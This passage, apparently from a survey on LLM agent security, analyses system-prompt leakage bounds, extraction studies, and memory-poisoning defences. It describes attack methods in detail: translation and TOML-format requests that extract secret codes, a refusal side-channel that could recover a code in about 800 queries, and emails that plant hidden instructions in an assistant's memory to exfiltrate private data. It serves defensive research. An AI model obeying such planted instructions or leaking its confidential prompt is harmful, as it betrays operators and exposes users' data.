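No attack succeeded where the channel was closed. This was nearly guaranteed, since the test checked for an exact random marker that the model was very unlikely to invent, and it would have missed a paraphrased secret. The result for delimiters is more informative. They tripled the number of leaked secrets, though 16 attempts are too few to establish a general effect. In the third game, a document told the model to print a marker. This attack never worked on the undefended models, so the game provides little evidence about the defences. None of the attacks adapted to the defence.

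### Properties that depend on the user's purpose

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that an action can't be judged without its context, because deleting a file may be sabotage or the job the user asked for. They propose four properties:

- *Task alignment*: the run as a whole pursues an objective that the user requested and the system allows.
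- *Action alignment*: each action serves that objective.
- *Source authorisation*: the instructions behind an action came from authenticated sources.
- *Data isolation*: information moves only where a permission graph allows it.

They define the checks using "oracle functions" (unrelated to Dongol's oracle), which are ideal procedures that nobody yet knows how to build reliably. One function identifies which inputs acted as instructions, and others judge whether an action or a whole run serves the user's objective.

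Siu and colleagues count it as legitimate when an agent follows a recipe from an unauthenticated website, because the user asked for that. Their combined definition therefore allows an unauthenticated source if the action serves the objective. In outline, it is

secure ⇔ task ∧ action ∧ (source ∨ action) ∧ isolation

But "action" is already required on its own, so the bracket is true whenever that requirement is met, and source authorisation has no effect. This conflicts with one of their examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but the formula would accept it unless the data isolation check failed.

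The four properties differ in how much a path query can establish, as do the conditions from PlanTERS and AgentSecBench:

| Property | What a path query can establish | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data isolation | Whether data from a source can reach a forbidden destination | Correct origins and permissions |
| Fence | Whether a revoked tool ran after an untrusted read | The order of events |
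| Channel closure | Whether a forbidden item has a route into the context | Recognition of the item in every form |
| Source authorisation | That it holds, if no untrusted text can reach the action | If a path exists, knowledge of which text acted as an instruction |
| Relative security | That it holds, if injections can't affect anything the attacker sees | Otherwise, a comparison of pairs of runs with the reference agent |
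| Action and task alignment | Nothing by itself | The user's purpose |

A wanted action and an unwanted one can have the same path, so telling them apart requires knowing the purpose. PlanTERS treats the plan as a record of what the user wanted, so it does not have to determine the purpose separately. Meeting Reply therefore passes even though the attacker never requested a meeting, and a planner that misunderstands the user would produce a reference agent with the same mistake.

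## How many bits of a system prompt can leak when a path exists

Any system prompt that affects an assistant's answers has a path to the people who read them, so we need to ask how much can leak along it. For some designs we can calculate a leakage capacity, the largest number of bits about a secret that a channel can reveal, whatever the attacker does. For ordinary chat this limit is far too high to offer any protection, so operators have to rely on tests of what models actually reveal.

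### Leakage as a better chance of guessing

Suppose the shop's discount code has four characters, each drawn at random from 32 letters and digits. There are 32⁴ = 2²⁰ possible codes, so the code has 20 bits. A customer who knows nothing else has a 1/2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of guessing it in one try.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an observation raises that chance. Let π(*x*) be the probability that the secret is *x* before the customer asks anything, and *C*(*x*, *y*) the probability that the assistant gives output *y* when the secret is *x*. In notation close to that of *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015), the chances of a correct guess before and after seeing the output are

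*V*(π) = max over *x* of π(*x*)

*V*(π, *C*) = Σ over *y* of [max over *x* of π(*x*)*C*(*x*, *y*)]

The leakage is log₂(*V*(π, *C*) / *V*(π)), so each bit doubles the chance.

Earlier work measured leakage with mutual information, roughly the average number of bits an output reveals. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), that average suits a channel people use many times but not an attacker who sees only a few outputs, so Smith proposed min-entropy leakage instead.

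Two faulty assistants can leak the same number of bits by mutual information but differ in how easily a customer can guess the code. Suppose the first prints the whole code in a tenth of its replies, at random, and otherwise reveals nothing. The second always reveals which quarter of the alphabet the code's first character comes from. Both leak two bits by mutual information. But after one reply, a customer of the first assistant can give the right code about one time in ten, while a customer of the second has a chance of 4/2²⁰, or 1 in 262,144. Min-entropy leakage is 16.7 bits for the first assistant and two bits for the second.

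### A limit that holds for every attacker

If a channel has only *N* possible outputs, one use can leak at most log₂ *N* bits. The proof takes one line. No probability *C*(*x*, *y*) exceeds 1, so

*V*(π, *C*) ≤ Σ over *y* of [max over *x* of π(*x*)] = *N* × *V*(π)

The chance of a correct guess therefore grows at most *N*-fold. The argument holds for models that sample their words at random, and it requires no assumptions about how they work.

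The bound also covers an attacker who chooses each question after reading the previous answer. Once the rule for choosing questions is fixed, the secret can affect only the answers. Since *k* answers form at most *N*ᵏ sequences, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret grows at most *N*ᵏ-fold. A clever rule only gets the attacker closer to this limit.

The min-capacity is the largest leakage over all starting probabilities π. It also bounds the leakage to attackers with other goals, such as those who get three tries or need only half the code, which is why *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls it the most robust estimate of leakage. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves a similar limit for mutual information, so analysts can bound a program's leakage by counting its possible outputs.

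Actual leakage may be far below capacity. In an example from *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), a check of a random 64-bit password has a capacity of one bit but leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by mutual information, because the typed password is almost always wrong. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example of ten parallel channels where the capacity bound is 4.11 bits and the true min-entropy leakage is 0.13 bits. A tighter bound, which sets aside very unlikely secrets, is 0.74 bits, but it requires knowing how likely each secret is.

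### Free text and yes-or-no answers in the shop

A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰⁰ possible values, which gives a capacity of

200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,322 bits

The code has only 20 bits, so one reply could contain it 166 times over. The limit is correct but useless.

Now suppose the decoding software lets the assistant answer only yes or no, as FIDES can do with its quarantined model. Each answer carries at most one bit. After ten queries, the customer's chance of guessing the code is at most

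2¹⁰ / 2²⁰ = 1/1,024

This holds even if a hidden instruction has taken over the model completely.

The true chance may be much smaller than the general limit. If the assistant answers only questions of the form "is this code valid?", a customer can test ten codes and then guess an eleventh, for a total chance of 11/2²⁰, or about 1 in 95,000. The general limit is 93 times higher because it also covers questions such as "is the first character in the first half of the alphabet?", each of which can halve the number of possible codes, so that twenty identify the code. PRISM would class each answer as only a signal (L1), but its levels describe how recognisable the content is and don't add up over repeated queries.

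The limit also depends on how predictable the secret is. If the shop had chosen the code "KETTLE10", a customer might have a 1 in 500 chance of guessing it before asking anything. Nine yes-or-no answers could multiply that chance by 512, which is enough to make the guess certain.

### Adding up the paths

The shop's assistant can also send emails, which gives the code a second way out. Network-flow theory provides a way to combine several paths, and McCamant and Ernst applied it to ordinary programs in 2008. Give each edge a capacity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it can carry during the whole interaction. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the secret to the reader. Anything the reader sees that depends on the secret has to cross the cut. If the edges in the cut have capacities *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, they can carry at most 2^(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)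 different combinations of messages, so the total leakage is at most

*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ

Every cut gives a valid limit, and the cut with the smallest total, called the minimum cut, gives the tightest one. Standard algorithms find this cut quickly.

Suppose that for each query the front agent A answers yes or no and may also request one fixed email, such as the return form, which the mail agent B then writes in its own words. The customer reads both. These are the capacities for ten queries:

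| Edge | Capacity |
|---|---|
| P → A (the code only) | 20 bits |
| A → R | 10 bits |
| A → I | 10 bits |
| I → B | 10 bits |
| B → T | About 33,000 bits |

Cutting A → R and A → I separates the code from the customer, and together those edges can carry at most 20 bits. The long emails don't raise this limit, because any information B has about the code must come through the parsed instruction I. But the limit now equals the length of the code, so ten queries could reveal all of it.

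A refusal that the customer can recognize also adds capacity, because each reply then has three possible values instead of two.

| What the customer can observe per query | Outcomes | Highest chance after ten queries | Queries that keep the chance below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Yes, no or a refusal | 3 | 1 in 18 | 6 |
| Yes or no, with or without an email | 4 | Certainty | 5 |
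| Yes, no or a refusal, with or without an email | 6 | Certainty | 3 |

Small additions to the design use up the margin quickly. If A also writes a delivery date into the instruction, and the code around it accepts any day in a year, the date can carry 8.5 bits. Three emails are then enough to carry the whole discount code. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code copy the date from the supplier's page. The shop also has to count everything else the customer can observe, such as how long a reply takes. Delegation between agents adds further edges.

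### What extraction attacks recover

The limit is useless for most assistants because they write free text. A model with room to print its whole prompt might still not do so, and researchers have been testing this for several years. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two important early efforts. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito systematically measured whether an attacker can recover a model's prompt from its outputs. PLeak automated the search for questions that extract the prompt by optimising them on "shadow" models that the attacker controls, then using them on the real target.

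Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, studied which features make a prompt easy to extract. In a family of models that differed only in size, the larger ones leaked more. Longer prompts were harder to recover in full, but attackers could nearly always get a run of 12 tokens from prompts averaging 663 tokens in a Llama-2 model. Attackers could also recover some tool descriptions word for word at lengths where they almost never recovered ordinary prose, even though tool descriptions contain web addresses and generated keys, which one might expect a model to garble. A discount code is therefore not safe just because it is random.

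Deployed applications did no better in a June 2026 study by Yang, Zeng and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, and sent each attack query ten times. Where they could, they asked the developer whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies had consistent content and two reviewers agreed. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. Some of the leaks that developers did not confirm may be false, because a model can invent the same plausible prompt repeatedly.

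About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Such instructions therefore often fail, but the study doesn't show how much they help because it gives no matching figure for the applications that didn't leak. Most of the leaked prompts contained only the application's rules. In 1.6% of cases, they included access secrets, such as a travel planner's key for a mapping service.

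### Nevan's 16-character secret

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a test called Nevan that covered far more models under identical conditions. It included all 363 text models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model's system prompt contained the same random 16-character code and forbade revealing it in any form, including translations and games. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. An attack counted as successful if the exact code appeared in a reply.

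The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 were unreachable or did not produce text. The successful messages were often simple:

- A single request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models.
- A request to rewrite them in simpler English, with the code unchanged, worked on another 67.
- Working alone for about five and a half hours, the agent obtained the code from 59 more.

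After that, progress nearly stopped. About 2,700 further conversations with the remaining models produced one more success.

A 16-character code drawn from 62 letters and digits has about 95 bits. A message that obtains the code with a success rate of one in 1,000 still leaks about 85 of them, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰ and the low success rate therefore subtracts about 10 bits. So these results are evidence of very large leaks, although Serpa and colleagues tested most models only until the first success and did not measure how often each message works.

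The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 revealed it. Newer training may well have made extraction harder, but the 50 negative results prove only that the attempted messages failed. The test also did not count partial or reworded leaks. The agent tried French first, so the many successes in French don't show that it works better than other languages.

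Refusing a direct request is also weak evidence that a model will protect its prompt. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts and kept the 46 that all seven tested models protected against direct questions. They then asked the models to print the instructions in various formats. More than 70% of the attempts succeeded for structured formats such as TOML, a configuration file format. Asking for "TOML comment format" worked better than asking for "TOML format". The models apparently treated the request as a formatting task.

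### Refusals that reveal part of the code

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the 50 models that kept the code in Nevan, but Serpa and colleagues found that its refusals could still give the code away. They asked the model to repeat lists of three-character strings, and some lists included "Hpw", the first three characters of the secret.

| Model | Refusals with random strings only | With "Hpw" added | With "hpw" added |
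|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Some of MiMo's replies included an explanation that an item on the list overlapped with confidential information. These replies are an example from a real model of the extra outcome in the shop calculation.

Nobody used these refusals to extract the whole code, but a rough estimate suggests that doing so would take only about 800 queries. Suppose an attacker already knows three consecutive characters. To find the next one, the attacker combines the last two known characters with each of the 62 candidates and puts half of these strings in a list. A refusal means the right string is in that half, so about six tests find the character, and the other 13 characters take about 78 tests. If the model refuses a list containing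 the right string only 40% of the time, repeating each test ten times reduces the chance of missing it to 0.6% and brings the total to about 780 queries. The refusals to "hpw" would cause some errors, and other fragments might behave differently.

### Leakage before and after defences

Nayan and colleagues compared five defences against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, which revise their queries based on the replies. They tested four small open models (GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), using publicly available prompts in place of secret ones. The table gives the range across the four models. Similarity measures how close the recovered text is in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 for the closest match.

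| Defence | Exact recovery, PLeak | Exact recovery, LeakAgent | Similarity, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 84–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the query | 28–90% | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 1–11% | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 0–1% | 1–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0% | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
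| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

The filter stopped most exact copies, but judging by the similarity scores, much of the content probably still leaked as paraphrase. Prompt Obfuscation replaces the prompt with an optimised version that should produce the same behaviour and be harder to read back. PromptKeeper runs a statistical test on each reply and, if the result indicates a leak, generates a new reply from a dummy prompt.

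AdvGuard, by Nayan and colleagues, examines only the user's queries. A classifier first checks each query for signs of extraction. AdvGuard also builds a graph of the session, connecting each query to the most similar earlier one. A small neural network then decides whether a large cluster of queries looks like an attack or ordinary follow-up questions. If the cluster looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the session. In tests with mixed traffic, AdvGuard wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries.

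AdvGuard's cluster analysis starts only after 30 related queries. Nearly all the first successes in Nevan took one or two messages, so AdvGuard would depend on its classifier to stop such attacks. The classifier alone caught only 69% of attack queries in one of the paper's tests, though it caught at least 95% in another. All the test prompts were in English, but more than half of Nevan's successes involved another language. The low leakage in the table may therefore not hold for attacks like Nevan's. Nayan and colleagues state that their results do not establish formal confidentiality, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

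Yang and colleagues also measured what defences cost ordinary users. They combined 50 realistic system prompts with attacks from online communities, earlier research and PLeak, and added about 5,000 harmless queries. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt they revealed and how useful they were. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
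|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptKeeper was almost perfect in the comparison by Nayan and colleagues but barely better than a plain instruction here. It scored about 2.5 for leakage on the two other models Yang and colleagues tested, again with less useful replies. The studies used different attacks, models and measures, so an operator can't look up a single leakage rate for a defence.

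SysVec and Prompt Obfuscation replace the text of the prompt with learned numbers that steer the model in a similar way. This leaves little readable text to extract, but it also loses some of the application's rules. Yang and colleagues' defence, AREA, keeps the text. They found that in successful attacks the model's attention shifts from the protective instruction to the attacker's query, so AREA adds a short sequence of trained vectors after the instruction that draws attention back to it. Training these vectors takes about nine minutes per prompt for the models in this comparison.

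The researchers then attacked AREA with knowledge of how it works. With specially designed queries, such as requests for an encoded copy, the leakage score stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. When an automated attacker revised its queries after reading the replies, leakage rose slowly and unevenly. In the hardest test, the researchers used the true prompt to pick the best queries, which a real attacker could not do. After 90 rounds, the similarity between the replies and the prompt reached about 0.67, roughly the same as with a plain protective instruction in the main tests. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to copy an application's rules.

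### Working backwards from ordinary answers

An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt without getting the model to quote or paraphrase it. Output inversion infers the instructions from ordinary answers. Each possible prompt *p* makes some answers more likely than others. If the attacker asks questions *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ in separate conversations and receives answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, then

Pr(*p* | answers) ∝ Pr(*p*) × Pr(*a*₁ | *p*, *q*₁) × … × Pr(*a*ₖ | *p*, *q*ₖ)

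The best guess is the prompt with the highest value. Suppose the shop's refund period is equally likely to be any whole number of days from 1 to 64. A customer can find the period with six honest questions by first asking whether the shop accepts a return on day 33, then halving the remaining range with each question.

If the discount code doesn't change the probabilities of the answers to ordinary questions, the same formula gives every possible code the same factors, and the customer learns nothing about the code from those answers. Inversion can therefore expose the rules that shape the answers, but a random code that has no effect on them can leak only if someone gets the model to use it.

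Serpa and colleagues describe PRSA, a 2025 attack on PromptBase, an online shop that sells prompts. Each listing shows one free example of the prompt's output. The attack used only that example to clone 46% of the sampled prompts, at 1% to 12% of the sale price. A clone doesn't need to reproduce the original wording. Liang and colleagues define "soft extraction" as obtaining a prompt whose average score on the task is within a chosen margin of the original's.

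Filters and query detectors are poorly suited to stopping inversion, because the questions can be ordinary and the answers need not quote the prompt. An operator can slow inversion by answering more briefly or less often, but customers would lose the same information.

### What each remedy does to the graph

Some remedies lower the limit, while others only make a leak less likely. The table shows the limit for the shop's 20-bit code after ten queries through the reply channel, with each remedy applied alone.

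| Remedy | Effect on the graph | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the code from the prompt | Deletes the code's edge to A | 0 bits |
| Allow only yes or no | Narrows A → R to one bit per query | 10 bits |
| Stop after ten free-text queries | Caps the total, but one reply already has room for the code | 20 bits |
| Filter the replies | Leaves A → R almost as wide | 20 bits |
| Block suspicious queries | Removes some of the traffic from U to A | 20 bits |
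| Add a protective instruction or AREA | Changes how A behaves, but no edge | 20 bits |

If the system prompt contains a secret code, filtering out replies that include the exact code barely reduces the number of bits the edge can carry, because those replies are a tiny fraction of all possible replies. The assistant can still spell the code backwards or put it in a table.

A filter can create a leak. Suppose it blocks any reply that contains the code, and a customer asks the assistant to repeat a list of 1,000 possible codes. The reply gets through unless the real code is on the list. The customer needs at most 1,049 such lists to cover every code. Once the filter blocks one, the customer can find the code in at most ten more requests by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. Deleting only the code from the reply would be worse, because the missing item would identify it immediately.

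Query limits work well with narrow answers, but the shop has to count queries across all its customers. Ten customers who each ask ten yes-or-no questions and pool the answers can get up to 100 bits, five times what they need. Replacing the code with a new random one resets the count, provided the new code doesn't depend on the old one.

Removing the code from the prompt is the only remedy in the table that reduces the limit to zero, and it works regardless of how the model behaves. Serpa and colleagues recommend it for anything the operator doesn't want users to see.

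If customers can still type a code at the checkout, that page is another path, because it reveals whether each guess is right. Ten tries have a 10/2²⁰ chance of finding the code, or about 1 in 105,000, but ten tries from each of 1,000 accounts raise that chance to about 1 in 105. Applying the discount automatically to qualifying accounts closes this path too.

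## Paths created by delegation, memory and retrieval

The limits worked out for the shop depend on its graph staying as drawn, but agents change their own graphs. When one agent gives another a task and access to a file, it adds an edge that wasn't there at design time. A note that an agent saves on Monday and reads on Friday connects two conversations that looked separate. A new entry in a search index can change which other entries an agent reads. A check that finds no path today doesn't rule out one tomorrow unless it also covers every change that could happen in between.

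### Whether a right can spread

Operating-system researchers faced this problem in the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a table with a row for each active party (such as a user or a program), a column for each thing a party might use, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

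"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether a given right can leak. The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table of access rights holds the machine's data, each command carries out one step, and the right leaks if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always answered the leakage question could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. Without commands that create rows or columns in the table, the question becomes decidable, though the answer may take impractically long to compute. Agent systems that start new agents and register new tools as they run have such commands.

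This result covers all possible sets of commands, and a particular set may be easy to analyse. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed this for the take-grant model in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*. The model is a graph of rights with four rules:

- *Take*: if *x* has the take right over *y*, *x* can copy any right that *y* holds.
- *Grant*: if *x* has the grant right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* holds.
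- *Create*: *x* can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- *Remove*: *x* can give up a right.

Suppose the shop's front agent A may read the customers' order records, D, and has the grant right over the mail agent B. One use of the grant rule changes the graph as follows:

| | Rights |
|---|---|
| Before | A may grant to B; A may read D |
| After | A may grant to B; A may read D; **B may read D** |

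Reading moves information from the records to the reader, so the application graph gains the edge D → B. Before the grant, order data could reach the email tool only by the path D → A → I → B → T, and the code that creates I, the parsed instruction, could check it. The new path D → B → T bypasses that code. The grant therefore breaks a policy that every path from D to T must pass through I.

When all the parties are active, *x* can eventually get a right over *y* exactly when some party already holds that right and a chain of take and grant edges connects that party to *x*. A search can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. The direction of the edges in the chain doesn't matter. For example, if A has the grant right over B but B doesn't have it over A, A can still obtain B's right to use the email tool. A creates a new node and gives B the grant right over it, B grants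 the email right to the new node, and A takes the email right from that node.

This requires B's cooperation. The search assumes that every party cooperates, which is a sensible assumption for agents that may obey injected text.

### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

Instead of predicting where rights may spread, a system can check authority at the moment of each action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a rule based on principals, meaning the users and agents that can author information. Ordinary code records the principals whose information reached the model or the important arguments of a tool call. For an action *a*, call this set DC(*a*), the decision context. The system allows *a* only if DC(*a*) is known and not empty, and

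every principal *u* in DC(*a*) has permission for *a*.

In the main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Both Ava and Ben have influenced the update, so both need permission to make it. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system. The rule keeps the principals' names instead of using a single "untrusted" label, so Ben's report can influence only actions that Ben could take himself.

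The names have to come from outside the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider two runs in which the model receives the same text, but an authorised person wrote it in one and an attacker in the other. A deterministic defence that receives only the model's input must produce the same result in both runs, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the legitimate one.

In the shop example, the rule blocks the delivery-date email because the supplier influenced it and has no permission to send email from the shop's account. The shop could grant the supplier that permission, but it would cover email to any recipient, so the rule would also allow an injected email to a stranger unless a separate check on the arguments blocked it.

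The confinement theorem states that no action runs if a principal who influenced it lacks permission, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The records identify the principal behind every input that influenced the action, including inputs that selected the tool or the recipient, and copying text never removes its original author.
3. The software applies the rule as stated.
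4. The action that runs is the one the system checked, under current permissions.
5. The decision context is known and not empty.

The proof is that everyone who influenced the action is in DC(*a*), by the second assumption, and everyone in DC(*a*) has permission, by the rule. Most of the difficulty is therefore in ensuring that the second assumption holds. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give an example where it fails. An attacker's gateway delivers a harmless message from a trusted person but withholds a conflicting message from someone else. The records include the author of the delivered message but not the gateway, although the gateway changed what the model did.

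The theorem also excludes messages, so it doesn't rule out the shop's assistant telling a customer the discount code. It covers only fixed permissions, because Conflux specifies delegation but doesn't enable it at runtime. The available AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show how well the rule blocks harmful actions or how many useful ones it refuses.

Each additional principal can only reduce what an agent may do, so the order of reading matters. An agent can sometimes finish a sensitive action before it opens an untrusted document. However, one of the paper's examples violates the paper's own rule. An agent reads A's document and performs an action that only A may take, then reads B's document and performs one that only B may take. A is still in the context at the second action, so that action should fail. The plan works only if the agent handles each document in a separate, isolated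 branch.

### Delegation along separate paths

An agent may receive authority from several directions. In *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), every request relies on one authenticated chain of delegations, and the agent can't silently add permissions from another chain. If a chain π runs through principals *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, and each delegation passes on a set of permitted operations *C*, the last agent's authority is at most what all the delegations have in common:

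*D*(π) ⊆ *C*(*v*₀, *v*₁) ∩ *C*(*v*₁, *v*₂) ∩ … ∩ *C*(*v*ₖ₋₁, *v*ₖ)

Suppose the mail agent B may read order records on a chain through the front agent and may send newsletters on a chain through a marketing agent. A single operation that needs both permissions, such as forwarding an order record to the newsletter list, fails on either chain. But B could read a record in one request on the first chain and send its contents in another request on the second. Both requests are within their limits, and the rule does not cover the text in B's context. To close this path, the shop would have to give B a separate context for each chain or label the data.

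Agent-ZTA can also reduce authority after delegation. If a monitor reports that an agent early in the chain may be compromised, the policy can remove write access from the agents that depend on it and let them keep read access. A report about an agent late in the chain can restrict the work of the agents above it, but only for the affected branch. The policy can also require refusal when status information is missing or outdated. These reductions depend on a detector that the model doesn't supply, and Khan and Syed present worked examples of decisions but no experiments.

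### An instruction that waits in memory

Memory can carry an instruction from a session where it does nothing to one where it does harm. A graph that starts afresh each round, like SEAgent's, has no edge between the two sessions unless the stored text keeps a record of its origin. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks work against an email assistant. The attacker can only send the user an email. When the assistant reads it, hidden instructions enter the assistant's long-term memory. They do nothing until the user mentions a topic such as tax or health, and then the assistant emails the user's private details to the attacker.

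One of the defences gives each session and each memory entry one of two labels, tainted or untainted, and follows four rules:

- P1: A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads outside content or retrieves a tainted memory.
- P2: It stays tainted until it ends.
- P3: Every memory written during a session gets the session's current label.
- P4: In a tainted session, code blocks every tool that sends anything out.

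The rules apply to the attack as follows:

| Session | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the attacker's email | The session becomes tainted (P1) |
| 1 | It saves the hidden instruction | The session is still tainted (P2), so the memory is too (P3) |
| 2 | The user asks about tax | The session is untainted |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the instruction | The session becomes tainted (P1) |
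| 2 | It tries to email the attacker | Code blocks the email (P4) |

Das and colleagues prove the general case by contradiction. If the email went out in the second session, P4 implies that the session was untainted. But the instruction must have been in the context to have any effect, and P1 to P3 imply that retrieving it taints the session, which contradicts P4. The proof holds for any wording and any number of intervening sessions, because none of the rules depends on either.

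It requires the labels to follow the text everywhere. Das and colleagues exclude the case where an assistant turns tainted content into an untainted memory. This could happen, for instance, if a user copied a sentence from one of the assistant's replies into a new session and asked the assistant to remember it, because the code would treat the sentence as the user's own.

### What the memory defences cost

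The researchers tested four kinds of memory: an explicit list of facts, a product called Mem0 that uses a model to extract facts from the conversation, a searchable archive of past conversations, and a window of recent text. For each kind of memory and each defence, a search program repeatedly rewrote the attack email using feedback from failed attempts. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the sensitive topic came up after 100 harmless sessions. The last column gives average task completion without an attack, as a range across the kinds of memory.

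| Defence | List | Mem0 | Archive | Window | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 74–99% |
| Store only the user's messages | n/a | 10% | 5% | 5% | 75–89% |
| Store nothing after an untrusted read | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 54–71% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | n/a | 59–89% |
| Label rules P1–P4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51–71% |

Without a defence, success rates were about as high after 100 sessions as immediately, so waiting did not help the user. The remaining 5% figures mean little, because the benchmark also recorded a 5% success rate for an undefended assistant with no memory.

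The averages don't show which tasks become impossible. If only the user's messages are stored, the assistant can't recall plans it proposed. Under the label rules, it can't read the inbox and then send a reply, which for many people is the main purpose of an email assistant. Das and colleagues report that the rules reduced two of the seven test workflows to zero. A third workflow, as described, also involves reading the inbox and sending a reply. But three zeros would limit the average to 57%, and the assistant with the archive scored 71%. So either the assistant could pass that test without sending anything after a read, or the software didn't apply P4 as stated.

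### Authority that follows the origin

Blocking all sending in a tainted session is crude, since the stored text may have nothing to do with the email. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a scheme called TMA-NM, which checks the value that makes an action consequential, such as the payee or the recipient. When the agent writes a memory, TMA-NM records its origin according to the channel the text arrived through. Anything later derived from that memory inherits the lowest trust among its sources. A value that came from untrusted memory may drive an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives one-time approval for that exact action.

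The scheme is designed to stop three ways of hiding an origin:

| Method | What happens | TMA-NM's response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent rewrites a web page as its own note | The note stays untrusted |
| Tool echo | A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied | Untrusted input makes the output untrusted |
| False agreement | The attacker plants the same claim in several places | Untrusted copies never count as confirmation |

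In the shop, the customer's address comes from the account and not from the supplier's page, so TMA-NM could allow the delivery-date email even though P4 would block it. This advantage depends on determining which memories influenced the address. If a model read several memories before choosing the address, their influence is as hard to establish as any other flow through a model call. Checking a value against trusted sources also doesn't show that the choice of that value was free of untrusted influence. If a planted note redirects a payment from one registered supplier to another, the second supplier's account number could still match the entries in two trusted registers.

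Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a small system. With three memory slots and up to two sessions, it found no violation in 3,270 reachable states. It did find violations when the system had no origin labels, or when decisions were based on content or on derivation records that an attacker could erase. A further machine check and a handwritten argument extend the safety result towards larger systems. All of this assumes that the original labels are correct.

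In tests on eight models, attacks that hid their origin succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 47% with a check on derivation records, and never with TMA-NM. In a reproduction of the Trojan Hippo attack, the attack succeeded against undefended agents 78% of the time, and TMA-NM again stopped every attempt. TMA-NM allowed all the legitimate actions that had trusted confirmation and asked the user about the rest. Without the option of confirmation, task completion fell from 96% to 77%. These tasks differ from those of Das and colleagues, so the results don't establish which scheme burdens users less.

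The comparison with capability-based defences such as CaMeL and FIDES is less informative. Louck's stand-in for them treats memory as clean, and it stopped none of the attacks. A version that stored labels with memories, as P3 requires, would be a stronger baseline.

### Choosing which true records an agent reads

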